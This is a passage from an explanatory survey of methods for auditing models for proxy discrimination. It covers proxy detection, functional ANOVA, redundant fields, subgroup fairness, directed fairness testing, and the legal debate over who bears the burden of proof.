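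A drawback of their choice is that two programs that always give the same output can get different results. If the retailer's no-use program checks for vitamins and for camping gear in separate steps, the vitamins step alone has an association of about 0.21 with pregnancy and an influence of about 0.31. An auditor with thresholds below these values would therefore report proxy use. She would not report it if the program looked up both products in a single step.

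### Finding proxies in trained models

The detection algorithm measures how strongly each expression in the program is associated with A and how much it influences the output. It returns the expressions that reach both thresholds, so that a person can judge whether each use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every case that meets their definition, among the kinds of expression it searches. The auditor needs the program, a representative dataset that records A, and a developer who isn't trying to evade the test.

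They tried it on a decision tree that predicted high income from about 48,000 census records. They withheld marital status from the tree and treated it as the forbidden input. The algorithm found a strong proxy in relationship status, another census question that is essentially a more detailed version of marital status. When they deleted that input and retrained the tree, its predictions had only a low association with marital status. But the new tree contained another proxy, which combined being aged 31 or under, being of one sex, and having a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Its association and influence both reached 0.1.

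A developer who deletes inputs one at a time could keep finding such proxies for a long time. Datta and colleagues instead replace the expression that acts as a proxy with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. In the income tree, this removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

In other datasets, the algorithm returned expressions that a person could plausibly accept or reject. A tree trained on an Indonesian survey of contraceptive use relied on education in a way that also predicted whether a woman was Muslim. A tree that predicted which students would struggle used short study time, which was a proxy for drinking alcohol but is also obviously relevant to grades. When Datta and colleagues planted a proxy for alcohol use at random positions in such a tree, the algorithm found it every time, as the proof guarantees.

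The algorithm's main weakness is that it examines expressions one at a time, so it can miss many differently written proxies that each have little influence but together have a lot. In a logistic regression, any subset of the terms counts as an expression, so the number to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Datta and colleagues note that a deep neural network would be prohibitively large when written as a program.

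### A faster search for linear models

For linear regression, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, made the search much faster. If the model is β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, they call

α₁β₁x₁ + … + αₙβₙxₙ

a component, where each α is between 0 and 1. A component can therefore include part of a term, because a mixture such as all of one term and 70% of another may predict A better than either term does alone. Its association with A is its squared correlation with A, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole model.

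In the lender's proxy model, the component 0.2P has an association of 0.64 and an influence of 0.2. The measure also detects reliance that a group comparison misses. In the version of the direct model where the bonus for A exactly offset the other group's higher incomes, both groups averaged 0.6, but the component 0.2A has an association of 1 and an influence of about 0.33.

Yeom and colleagues search for the most influential component whose association with A is at least ε, rather than listing components one by one. They represent inputs as arrows, with lengths reflecting variances and the angles between them reflecting correlations. The qualifying components lie inside a cone around the arrow for A. Finding the longest one exactly can be hard, so they also solve an approximate version, which takes under a second. The approximation never misses a proxy but sometimes reports one that isn't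 there.

Yeom and colleagues applied this method to the Strategic Subject List, a score that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. They couldn't inspect the scoring model, so they trained a linear substitute on the same eight inputs, using 290,085 people recorded as Black or White. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.02, the most influential had an influence of 0.23. With a minimum association of 0.03, the highest influence was 0.11, and with a minimum of 0.05, it was less than 0.01. They take this as consistent with the creator's claim that the score avoids inputs that could lead to discrimination.

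The associations are low, since 0.03 corresponds to a correlation of 0.17. But the substitute explained about 80% of the variation in the scores, so the test could have missed a proxy in the remaining roughly 20%.

Yeom and colleagues also let an auditor exempt one input whose use she considers justified. A proxy is exempt if it stops being a proxy without that input, and if it isn't much more closely associated with A than the input alone is. The second condition is needed because a harmless-looking input can strengthen the exempt one. For example, if x₁ is exempt, x₂ might be uncorrelated with A while x₁ + x₂ equals A. With gang membership exempt, no remaining component of the Chicago model had an association with race above 0.033.

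### Removing what the other inputs reveal

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure how much a model relies on A through other inputs, using only queries to the model. They edit the other inputs as little as possible until A can't be predicted from them, then run the original model on the edited data. They define the indirect influence of A as the resulting fall in accuracy.

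For an input such as income in dollars, they give both groups the same distribution while keeping everyone's rank within her own group. An applicant at the 70th percentile of her group gets the 70th-percentile income of a distribution halfway between the two groups'. For a yes-or-no input, they change the value for just enough people to give both groups the same share of yeses. In the lender's data, 90% of applicants with A = 1 have P = 1, compared with 10% of the rest. Equalising both shares at 50% changes the postcode of 40% of applicants, which moves their scores from the proxy model by 0.2. If repayment depends on A, the expected loss rises from 0.194 to 0.21.

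As with shuffling, accuracy can stay the same if A doesn't help to predict repayment, so Adler and colleagues also compare the new outputs with the model's original outputs, a measure they call consistency.

Adler and colleagues tested their method on 6,000 artificial cases with a decision tree that used only one input, the row number. Two other inputs were the row number doubled and the row number negated. Removing the row number reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing either of the others reduced it to 53%. Under an earlier method based on random shuffling, the unused inputs showed no effect. In census data, one column gives a person's education in words and another gives it as a number. The two columns received different scores under the shuffling method but equal scores under Adler and colleagues' method.

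Like the conditional version of a Shapley value, this method assigns influence to inputs that the model never reads. It is designed to do this, but as a result it can flag uses that Datta and colleagues would allow. It would detect the retailer's masked use, but it could also flag the no-use version, because removing information about pregnancy might change a purchase of vitamins into one of alcohol and so change who gets the advertisement. If incomes differ between groups, it would also assign influence to A when the model used only income.

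Adler and colleagues' method can also miss influence, because it edits one input at a time. Suppose the form recorded S and D but not A. Neither predicts A on its own, so the method would leave both unchanged, although together they determine A.

### Hard cases

Researchers and lawyers disagree about what counts as proxy discrimination. In his survey *What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Michael Tschantz describes definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects or intentions. Datta and colleagues combine the first two by requiring that the proxy be associated with A and causally affect the output. Yeom and colleagues contrast this with a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues, which considers only causal relationships between A and the output. Under such a definition, as with counterfactual fairness, the conclusion about the lender's use of postcode could depend on whether A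 determines where people live.

The retailer that hides its targeting differs in intention from the lender whose software moved A's weight to the postcode without anyone intending it, but an auditor can't determine intentions from a model. Statisticians also use "proxy" for an input that stands in for something hard to observe. The diploma in the *Griggs* case was supposed to stand in for ability in this way, though a diploma can be a proxy in both senses at once.

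A proxy is hard to judge because part of its weight may be legitimate. Suppose the postcode has a real effect, so that applicants repay with probability 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.1P + 0.2A. If the lender drops A, the weight on the postcode becomes 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.26, where the 0.16 comes from the missing A. An auditor who knows that postcodes predict repayment might accept the whole weight. To separate the two parts, she needs records that include A. She can then fit the model with A and see the weight fall to 0.1. The lender could keep only the legitimate part by training with A and then entering the same value of A for everybody, but it would have to collect A.

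A threshold on association can miss a weak proxy that has a large weight. Suppose an input W matches A for only 55% of applicants and the lender gives it a weight of 0.4. The two groups' average scores then differ by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A weight of 0.05 on the postcode would produce the same gap, since 0.05 × 0.8 is also 0.04. On Yeom and colleagues' measure, the association with A is 0.01 for W and 0.64 for the postcode. An auditor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the postcode and miss W, even though both harm the same group by the same amount. A threshold low enough to catch W would also flag many inputs whose association with A is incidental.

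In the third hard case, a hundred harmless-looking inputs together form a strong proxy. If each matches A for 55% of applicants and they are independent of one another within each group, a majority vote among them would identify A about 84% of the time. If repayment depends on income and A as before, and the lender drops A, least squares gives each input a weight of about 0.01. Changing any one of them moves a score by only that much, so none would look worth deleting. Together they leave a gap of about 0.10 between the groups, half the original 0.2.

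Yeom and colleagues' search would find this proxy as a component with an association of 0.50 and an influence of 0.11. A tree or a neural network could spread the same information over many separate steps, and no method in this section guarantees that an auditor would find it there. A comparison of average scores would still show the gap, but not where it came from.

### Reliance and evidence

These definitions establish whether a model uses a proxy, but not how much use the data would justify. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured this for four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each prompt described two simulated patients, and the model chose which should have priority. In the main test, each patient had twelve numeric fields. Eight always carried information about the patient's true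 risk. The other four were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The prompt never mentioned the groups, and group membership had no direct effect on risk.

Wu and Xiao generated the data themselves, so they could set how much the proxies predicted. In each of 99 pairs of patients, they gave one patient the proxy values she would have had in each group and kept everything else the same. They showed each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever patient came first. They measured reliance as the percentage-point change in how often the model chose that patient.

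Wu and Xiao compared this with two references. One is the choice of someone who knows the rule that generated the risks. The other, the reference learner, is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 example patients and risk scores that appeared in the prompt. When the proxies predicted nothing, the reference learner's average reliance was zero, but the language models' was not. They then raised the proxies' predictive value in steps, until the proxies accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The slope in the table is how many points a model's reliance rose for each one-point rise in the reference learner's.

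| Model | Reliance when proxies predicted nothing | Slope as proxies became predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 0.08 |

A slope of 1 would mean that a model adjusted as much as the learner did. The pooled slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, including a second set of runs with different field names. The GPT figures are less certain because its answers vary from run to run. When Wu and Xiao repeated the measurement twice, GPT's average reliance was 21 points instead of 29, and its slope was 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53), still well below 1.

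DeepSeek's results show why a changed decision isn't enough to tell whether the reliance was warranted. Its reliance on the proxies was 24 points when they predicted nothing and 21 points when they were most predictive, so an ordinary swap test would have found almost the same effect both times. Nearly all of the reliance was unjustified by the data in the first case, but in the second the learner's own reliance was 23 points. DeepSeek had apparently not responded to the evidence at all, and was close to the right amount by coincidence.

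The comparison depends on the reference learner's assumptions. The learner assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the fields plus normally distributed noise, and it starts with each weight equally likely to be positive or negative. It is given the size of the noise, but not the weights or which of them are zero. These assumptions suit the simulation, but nobody told the language models that the rule was linear, so Wu and Xiao present the learner as one explicit standard among several possible ones. Its estimates also vary with the sample. In a version where the proxies were categories, its reliance was −5 points even though the proxies predicted nothing, but an error of that size could not explain a reliance of 21 to 29 points.

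Applying the method to real lending would raise a further problem, because Wu and Xiao made sure that the hidden group had no direct effect on risk. If A did affect repayment, a reference learner without access to A would give the postcode a weight of 0.16, and an auditor would count that much reliance as warranted by the evidence. The weight would be justified for predicting repayment, but it is the same weight that moved to the postcode when the lender deleted A.

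Part of the excess reliance seems to come from the models treating larger values as signs of greater need. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four categories and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carried the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing.

| Model | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference, with 95% interval |
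|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |

An auditor can repeat this test on a deployed model without retraining it. Credit tiers, income bands and neighbourhood deprivation scores are natural places to start because they have an obvious direction and often differ between groups.

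Field names also mattered. Without example patients, replacing medical names with names about neighbourhoods and occupations reduced reliance by 7 to 21 points. This may reflect caution about social information, or the models may have interpreted the names correctly, since a high "community health index" suggests less need for care. With the examples, all four models relied on the renamed proxies too.

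Wu and Xiao also tested Claude on 1,200 pairs of real hospital records from patients with diabetes, using the patient's insurer and source of admission as proxies for race. Replacing these proxies with values typical of the other group changed Claude's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But Claude could use the insurer. When they made insurance predictive and changed it from a private plan to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, Claude's choices moved by 40 points, where the rule justified 10.

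Accuracy was a poor predictor of reliance. In two tests that differed only in the example patients, Claude misranked 27.3% and 25.8% of pairs, but its reliance was +10 points in one and −8 in the other. The order of the patients in the prompt also affected the results. When Wu and Xiao kept only the pairs on which DeepSeek gave the same answers in both orders, its reliance with examples fell from 24 points to about 3, so most of the effect was in choices that the order could also change. Reliance disappeared in a smaller test where the prompt gave Claude the scoring rule and its weights.

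## Reliance that shows only in combinations of inputs

Every applicant's score from the lender's combination model changes when the auditor changes A, yet the model passed the group comparison, the broken-link test and a probe. It passed because these tests measure only the effect A has by itself, and in this model the effect of A depends on the application channel S.

### Main effects and interactions

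Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, separates the two kinds of effect. It writes a model as a sum of parts that depend on no input, one input, two inputs and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The first part, f₀, is the average output. We find the main effect fᵢ by fixing input i, averaging the output over the other inputs as they occur in the population, and subtracting f₀. We find the interaction fᵢⱼ by fixing inputs i and j, averaging over the rest, and subtracting f₀ and the two main effects. Interactions among three or more inputs follow the same pattern.

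| Part | Direct model | Combination model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of income | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
| Main effect of A | ±0.1 | 0 |
| Interaction of A and S | 0 | ±0.1 |

The average signed change in a swap test equals f_A(1) − f_A(0), which is only the main effect, so it is zero for the combination model. The gap between the groups' average scores equals the same quantity if A is independent of the other inputs. The change from a single swap also includes the interaction, which moves the score up or down by 0.2. These movements cancel in the average signed change but not in the average absolute change.

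The effects cancel exactly only because half the applicants use each channel. If 80% applied at a branch, the two groups' average scores would differ by 0.12. A lender that steered applicants towards its branches could therefore create a gap between the groups' average scores without changing the model.

The decomposition also explains why A's Shapley value in the combination model is half its value in the direct model. A Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*). In the direct model A keeps its whole main effect of 0.1, while in the combination model it splits an interaction of 0.1 with S. A's share shrinks further when the interaction involves more inputs. Suppose the extra 0.2 went to applicants with an odd number of 1s among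 A and nine other coin-toss inputs. A's Shapley value would be only 0.01 in size, although every swap of A would still move the score by 0.2.

Fumagalli and colleagues call an input's main effect alone its pure effect, and its main effect plus all its interactions its full effect. Permutation importance measures a full effect, while the Shapley value measures a partial effect, which lies between the two. Pure and full effects can differ greatly in trained models. In a model fitted to California housing data, median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mostly through interactions involving latitude and longitude. In a sentiment classifier given the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive full effect.

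*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a test for biases that cancel in the final scores. An auditor trains a classifier to predict A from the Shapley values of each decision, and the thesis treats success above chance as proof that the model treats the groups differently. The test would catch the version of the direct model in which a bonus for A exactly offsets lower incomes, because A's Shapley value differs between the groups. But it would miss the combination model, because A and S each have a Shapley value of +0.05 if they differ and −0.05 if they match, and both values are equally common in the two groups. The test would also flag a model that used only income if incomes differed between the groups, so success above chance is weaker evidence than the thesis suggests.

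### Several fields that record one fact

Redundant fields can hide reliance even from an auditor who measures absolute changes. Suppose A is gender, which the application form records through a title, a first name and a pronoun. The model adds 0.2 to the score if at least two of these three fields indicate A = 1. The fields agree on every real application, so the model scores those applications exactly as the direct model does.

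If the auditor changes only the title, only the first name or only the pronoun, the other two fields still form a majority and the score stays the same. She could test every application in the lender's records this way and never see a change. Shuffling one field doesn't change any output either, so each field's model reliance is exactly 1.

Shapley values do better. Before the auditor knows any of the fields, the expected bonus is 0.1. In the interventional version, learning one field leaves it at 0.1, because the other two come from the same randomly chosen applicant, so they agree with each other and decide the vote. For an applicant with A = 1, learning a second field raises the expected bonus to 0.2, and learning the third adds nothing. Each field comes second in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

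The table shows what happens when the auditor changes or shuffles several fields together as one input. Model reliance is calculated assuming that applicants repay with probability 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2A.

| Fields treated as one input | Change in score after a swap | Model reliance | Shapley value, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Title and first name | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.1 |

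Grouping all three fields restores the direct model's results. Without grouping, the Shapley values are correct but easy to overlook, since ten copies of A would get 0.01 each and might rank below inputs that hardly matter. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) describes a simple case of this dilution, in which the outcome depended on only one of two perfectly correlated inputs, but each received half of the pair's importance.

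*Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports an example from a classifier of astronomical objects. Three inputs describing an object's apparent size had individual importances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.0007, but their importance was 0.0021 when they were shuffled together. In a second model, trained without redshift (a measure of how far an object's light has shifted towards red), their joint importance was 0.1422. Yet engineered size features added no measurable accuracy once the model had the objects' colours, so the paper treats 0.1422 as a measure of how much that model relies on size rather than how much the features improve it.

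Shuffling one input at a time can overstate or understate the importance of correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch found that it overstated their importance when the model extrapolated badly. Here it understates their importance because the unshuffled inputs still carry the information.

Grouping works only if the auditor knows which fields belong together. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) removes that requirement by shuffling every pair of inputs, which would expose the three-field model. But if the form recorded gender in five fields and the model followed the majority, changing any two would have no effect. An auditor could instead measure how well each field predicts A and group the ones that predict it well, though this search would miss a proxy built from many fields that each predict A only weakly.

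*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends shuffling each group's inputs together if the groups are almost uncorrelated with one another, and retraining without a group if the groups are correlated. As with single inputs, retraining produces a new model, so it doesn't show whether the original used the group.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can also miss reliance on a combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population where race (Black or White) and sex are independent and evenly split. A classifier approves Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. It approves half of each racial group and half of each sex, so it looks fair by either characteristic, but it rejects every Black woman and every White man. The paper calls this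 fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally.

The obvious remedy is to examine more groups, but an auditor can't demand equal results for every conceivable one. Any imperfect classifier would fail for the group consisting of the people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to groups that a chosen type of rule can define from protected characteristics, such as "female and over 60". They then weight each gap by the group's size. A classifier passes if, for every such group g,

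Pr(g) × |Pr(approved) − Pr(approved | g)| ≤ γ,

where γ is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting keeps the audit from reacting to chance results in tiny groups, but it also limits protection for them. If the classifier rejected everyone in a group that made up 1% of the population, the violation would be only 0.005.

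To find the worst group, the auditor trains a second classifier to predict the model's decisions from the protected characteristics alone. She doesn't need to know what the model's other inputs are. Kearns and colleagues prove that predicting the decisions this way is essentially the same problem as finding an unfair group. When the model approves half of all people, a group with a violation of γ yields a predictor with an accuracy of at least ½ + γ. Conversely, a predictor with that accuracy picks out a group such that either the group or its complement has a violation of at least γ/2.

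The equivalence is discouraging because finding the best such predictor is hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, there are populations on which no algorithm can reliably find it in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of characteristics, whether groups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no characteristics or by a weighted sum and a cutoff. Computing time is more of an obstacle than data, because with d yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor can estimate the rates for 2ᵈ groups to a given precision from a sample that grows only in proportion to d.

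Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that the problem remains hard even in a very simple setting, where the characteristics follow independent normal distributions and each group lies on one side of a flat boundary through the centre of the population. If a problem called Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee in this setting to find a group whose violation is at least a fixed fraction of the worst group's, however small that fraction. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so a search could still succeed on a particular lender's records.

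Kearns and colleagues tried such a search on records of 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected characteristics that mostly described racial composition. Their algorithm alternates between training a classifier to predict high violent crime and searching for the group whose false positive rate differs most from the overall rate. The resulting classifiers ranged from a 12% error rate with a violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no violation that the search could find. Always predicting low crime would give a 30% error rate. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), used four datasets and found that classifiers trained to be fair only on each characteristic separately still had substantial violations in subgroups.

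However, the search used linear regression, which can miss interactions. In the balanced population of the original example, a regression of the decisions on race and sex gives both a weight of zero.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower method that can prove it has found the worst group. The researchers tested it on California census records, searching for groups with unusually high or low rates of the recorded outcome. One dataset had 12 protected characteristics, which defined 56,008,799 overlapping groups. For groups defined by combinations of characteristics, the method found the worst one and proved it was the worst. For groups defined by weighted sums, it ran out of time before it could prove this, but it still consistently found larger violations than GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues. The researchers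 warn that GerryFair could therefore certify a model as fair when a better search would find a violation.

Neither search can say much about groups with few members, and the dataset with 56 million groups contained only 138,554 people.

### Reliance confined to rare cases

A model may also use A only in unusual circumstances. Suppose 1% of applicants want a bridging loan, and the lender's score is 0.3 + 0.4I, plus 0.3 for bridging applicants with A = 1. Changing A moves a bridging applicant's score by 0.3, compared with 0.2 in the direct model. But across all applicants, the average absolute change is only 0.003, and so is the gap between the groups' average scores.

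An auditor comparing average scores would need about 70,000 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If she compared only bridging loans, she would need about seven per group by the same approximate formula, and she could expect to find those among 700 applicants from each group. Knowing to check bridging loans therefore reduces the data she needs a hundredfold. Random swaps would also find the effect quickly when bridging loans are 1% of applications, but not when they are one in 100,000.

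This is a reason to report the largest effects, and the cases where they occur, as well as the averages. *CIFA* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for face-analysis models. It compares accuracy across demographic groups, contextual attributes, and combinations of the two, and ranks the groups by how far their accuracy falls. But it can test only the attributes someone has listed. Karvonen and Marks found differences between groups that appeared when a hiring prompt included a company's name and culture, details an auditor could easily fail to list.

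### Searching the combinations

With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If the auditor knows that A is a single field, she needs to consider only the 99 pairs and 4,851 triples that contain it, and she can avoid testing these by measuring absolute changes on a broad range of cases. She needs the full search when she doesn't know which fields carry A. Suppose she explains one prediction by replacing inputs with baseline values. Testing each input and each pair takes 5,051 queries, including one with no replacements, and adding the triples brings the total to 166,751. If her estimates are noisy, testing all the pairs at the 5% level will produce about 250 false alarms even if no interactions exist.

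*Shapley interaction indices* summarise how much two inputs contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula

φᵢⱼ = Σ_K [|K|! (n − |K| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(K ∪ {i, j}) − v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K ∪ {j}) + v(K)],

where K runs over all sets of the other inputs, |K| is the number of inputs in K, and v is the expected score, as before. A positive index is supposed to indicate that the inputs complement each other, and a negative one that they are redundant. In the lender's combination model, the index for A and S is +0.1 for applicants who get the bonus and −0.1 for those who don't. The second figure reflects a lower score and has nothing to do with redundancy. Averaging the index over applicants would again give zero, so the auditor needs its absolute value.

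The index can also miss redundancy. In the three-field model, the title and first name together contribute 0.1 more than the sum of their separate contributions if the pronoun is unknown, and 0.1 less if it is known. The formula weights these two cases equally, so the interventional index is zero for every pair of fields. The reliance appears only in the index for all three fields together, which is −0.2 for an applicant with A = 1.

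Calculating exact indices for 100 inputs would require running the model on about 10³⁰ combinations, so researchers estimate the indices instead. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that runs the model on a sample of combinations, fits decision trees to the outputs as a proxy for the model, and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. Across 54 datasets, this method had lower errors than the best earlier ones with both small and large numbers of queries.

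The results still describe the trees unless the analyst corrects for the difference between the trees and the model. The trees assign an interaction of exactly zero to any inputs that never occur together on one path, so an interaction that the sample missed can look absent. The correction is noisy, and more so for interactions among more inputs. For a large model, Thies and colleagues recommend it only if the number of queries is much greater than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs and k is the largest number of inputs in an interaction. With 100 inputs, that means far more than 100 queries for pairs and far more than 10,000 for triples.

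*META-ANOVA* (2024) uses the trained model to discard unnecessary candidate interactions before fitting the decomposition. Any such screen needs care when fields are redundant, because a rule that discarded every input with no effect of its own would discard all three records of gender.

*Directed search* looks for individual cases in which changing A changes the decision. As *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes it, the program creates two cases that differ only in A, then repeatedly alters their other inputs in ways that seem likely to produce different decisions. This could find a bridging loan that random sampling would rarely include. Some programs use gradients to search near the decision cutoff, which requires access to the model's internals. *MAFT* (2024) instead estimates the gradients from queries and reports that the estimates are accurate enough to guide the search.

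*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reviews existing methods and finds that those without access to a model's internals are slow and produce duplicate test cases, while those with access often produce unnatural ones. A directed search may also miss reliance that begins abruptly, because nearby cases don't show which changes would lead to it. In the three-field model, a search can succeed if it first makes the first name and pronoun disagree and afterward changes only the title, because the title then determines the output. But no real application contains such a mismatch, and a search that kept the first name and pronoun consistent would find nothing.

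Finding many responsive cases doesn't show how many real applicants the reliance affects, because the program chose the cases for their responsiveness. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) similarly notes that these searches typically show that discriminatory cases exist but don't measure the significance of differences between groups. To estimate how common the effect is, the auditor would have to find a feature the cases share, such as a request for a bridging loan, and run swap tests on a random sample of real applications with that feature.

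## Which evidence is enough

Suppose an auditor submits an application to the lender's direct model, then changes A and resubmits it, and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This proves the model is sensitive to A, provided that she changed nothing else, queried the model the lender actually uses, and got the same two scores when she repeated the queries.

No single output can prove that a model is insensitive to A. The auditor has to test every combination of inputs, as she can with the lender's short form, or prove it from the code. If she changes A in n random applications and no decision changes, she has only an upper bound of about 3/n on the share of decisions that depend on A. She also has to say which sense of reliance she tested. For example, she can prove with sixteen queries that the proxy model ignores the entry A, but its average scores for the two groups still differ by 0.16.

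People therefore disagree about how much evidence should clear a model, and about whether the auditor or the developer should have to supply it.

### The burden of proof

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. She has to prove a violation if she presumes that the model complies with the rule, whereas the developer has to prove compliance if she presumes that it doesn't.

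When data are limited, the auditor's starting presumption can decide the result. Suppose a rule allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. The auditor has records of 100 applicants from each group, and the lender approves about half of them. She accepts a 5% risk of rejecting her presumption when it is true. If she presumes compliance, she can report a violation only when the observed gap exceeds about 16 points. If she presumes a violation, she can't clear the lender even when the observed approval rates are identical, because a lender with a real gap of more than 5 points could easily produce such records by chance. Even with identical rates, she would need records of about 540 applicants per group to clear it.

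Cen and Alur point out that a presumption of compliance rewards developers for disclosing as little as possible. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly audits of hiring software. The city's rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but don't specify whether the auditor should presume compliance or what period the data must cover. An employer who expects the auditor to presume compliance therefore has a reason to hand over data from only a short period.

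The wording of the presumption also matters, because a significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it. If an auditor presumes that a hiring tool complies, and it does, collecting more data won't give her a significant result except by chance.

Repeated audits increase the risk of a false alarm. If a lender complied all year and an auditor tested it every month on new data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the lender could have up to a 46% chance of failing at least once.

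### Clearing a model when swaps change nothing

Some people would accept a clean swap test as sufficient. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The rule forbids A to affect a decision.
2. A affects a decision only if changing A, while the other inputs stay fixed, would change the output.
3. The auditor changed A in all the relevant cases, and no output changed.
4. So the model complies.

Anyone who defines fairness as noninterference already accepts the second premise. In American credit law, its closest supporters are people who think a ban on disparate treatment protects borrowers well enough. Some of them said so in comments on a 2026 change to the lending rules, but they counted the intentional use of a proxy as disparate treatment, so even they would presumably want more than a test that only swaps A.

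The second premise is the weak one. A bank that practised redlining could pass this test, because the bank decided by neighbourhood and the auditor changed only the borrower's race.

Defenders of a narrow rule can answer that lawmakers who object to decisions based on neighbourhood should forbid those too. This is a good answer when there are one or two known proxies, but a poor one when a hundred inputs each reveal a little about A, because lawmakers would have to forbid most of the form. A narrow rule also lets a lender with a short form check compliance before it receives any applications, and the result stays the same if the mix of applicants changes, whereas a gap between groups may change.

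### Making the developer explain a gap

A different argument starts from outcomes:

1. A rejected applicant usually can't examine the model, but the lender can.
2. If neither chance nor an evident legitimate factor explains a gap between groups, there is reason to suspect that the model relies on A or on a proxy the lender can't justify.
3. Once there is reason for suspicion, whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it.
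4. So an unexplained gap should oblige the lender to justify its model.

The conclusion concerns who must respond next and doesn't treat the gap as proof of reliance. Supporters of disparate-impact law, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, hold a version of this view. The Alliance sued in May 2026 to restore that law for credit (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are businesses that test models, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

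Opponents reply that the threat of liability leads companies to do what the law forbids. A lender that fears a lawsuit over a gap may consider applicants' race when it designs its policies, to even out the results. President Trump made this objection in Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), writing that such liability "all but requires" businesses to engage in racial balancing.

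The objection is partly right, since a lender can equalise error rates by setting a different cutoff for each group, which uses A openly. But a lender that has to justify a gap can still keep it if there is a good reason for it. In the original example, where repayment depends only on income, the lender could replace the proxy model with 0.4 + 0.4I. This would remove the gap of 0.16 and lower the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.20, so the lender would have no good reason to keep the postcode.

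The choice is harder if A does help predict repayment. The best model without A then uses the postcode, and its average scores for the two groups differ by 0.128. Dropping the postcode would remove the gap but raise the expected loss by about 3%, from 0.1936 to 0.20. Somebody has to decide whether removing the gap is worth that increase, because tests of the model can't determine this.

The lender also needs records of A to compare the two models, even though neither takes A as an input. Supporters see the comparison as ordinary testing. A critic could say that considering racial results when choosing a model is itself a decision based on race. A group comparison also has a technical limit, since the combination model produces no gap between groups.

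### Where American law stands

Disparate-treatment law is the closest legal counterpart to the argument from swaps, and disparate-impact law is a version of the argument from gaps. The match with swaps is loose because disparate treatment concerns purpose. If swapping A changes the score, the model responds to A, but this doesn't show whether anyone at the lender intended it to. To establish intent, an investigator would need design documents, emails or testimony.

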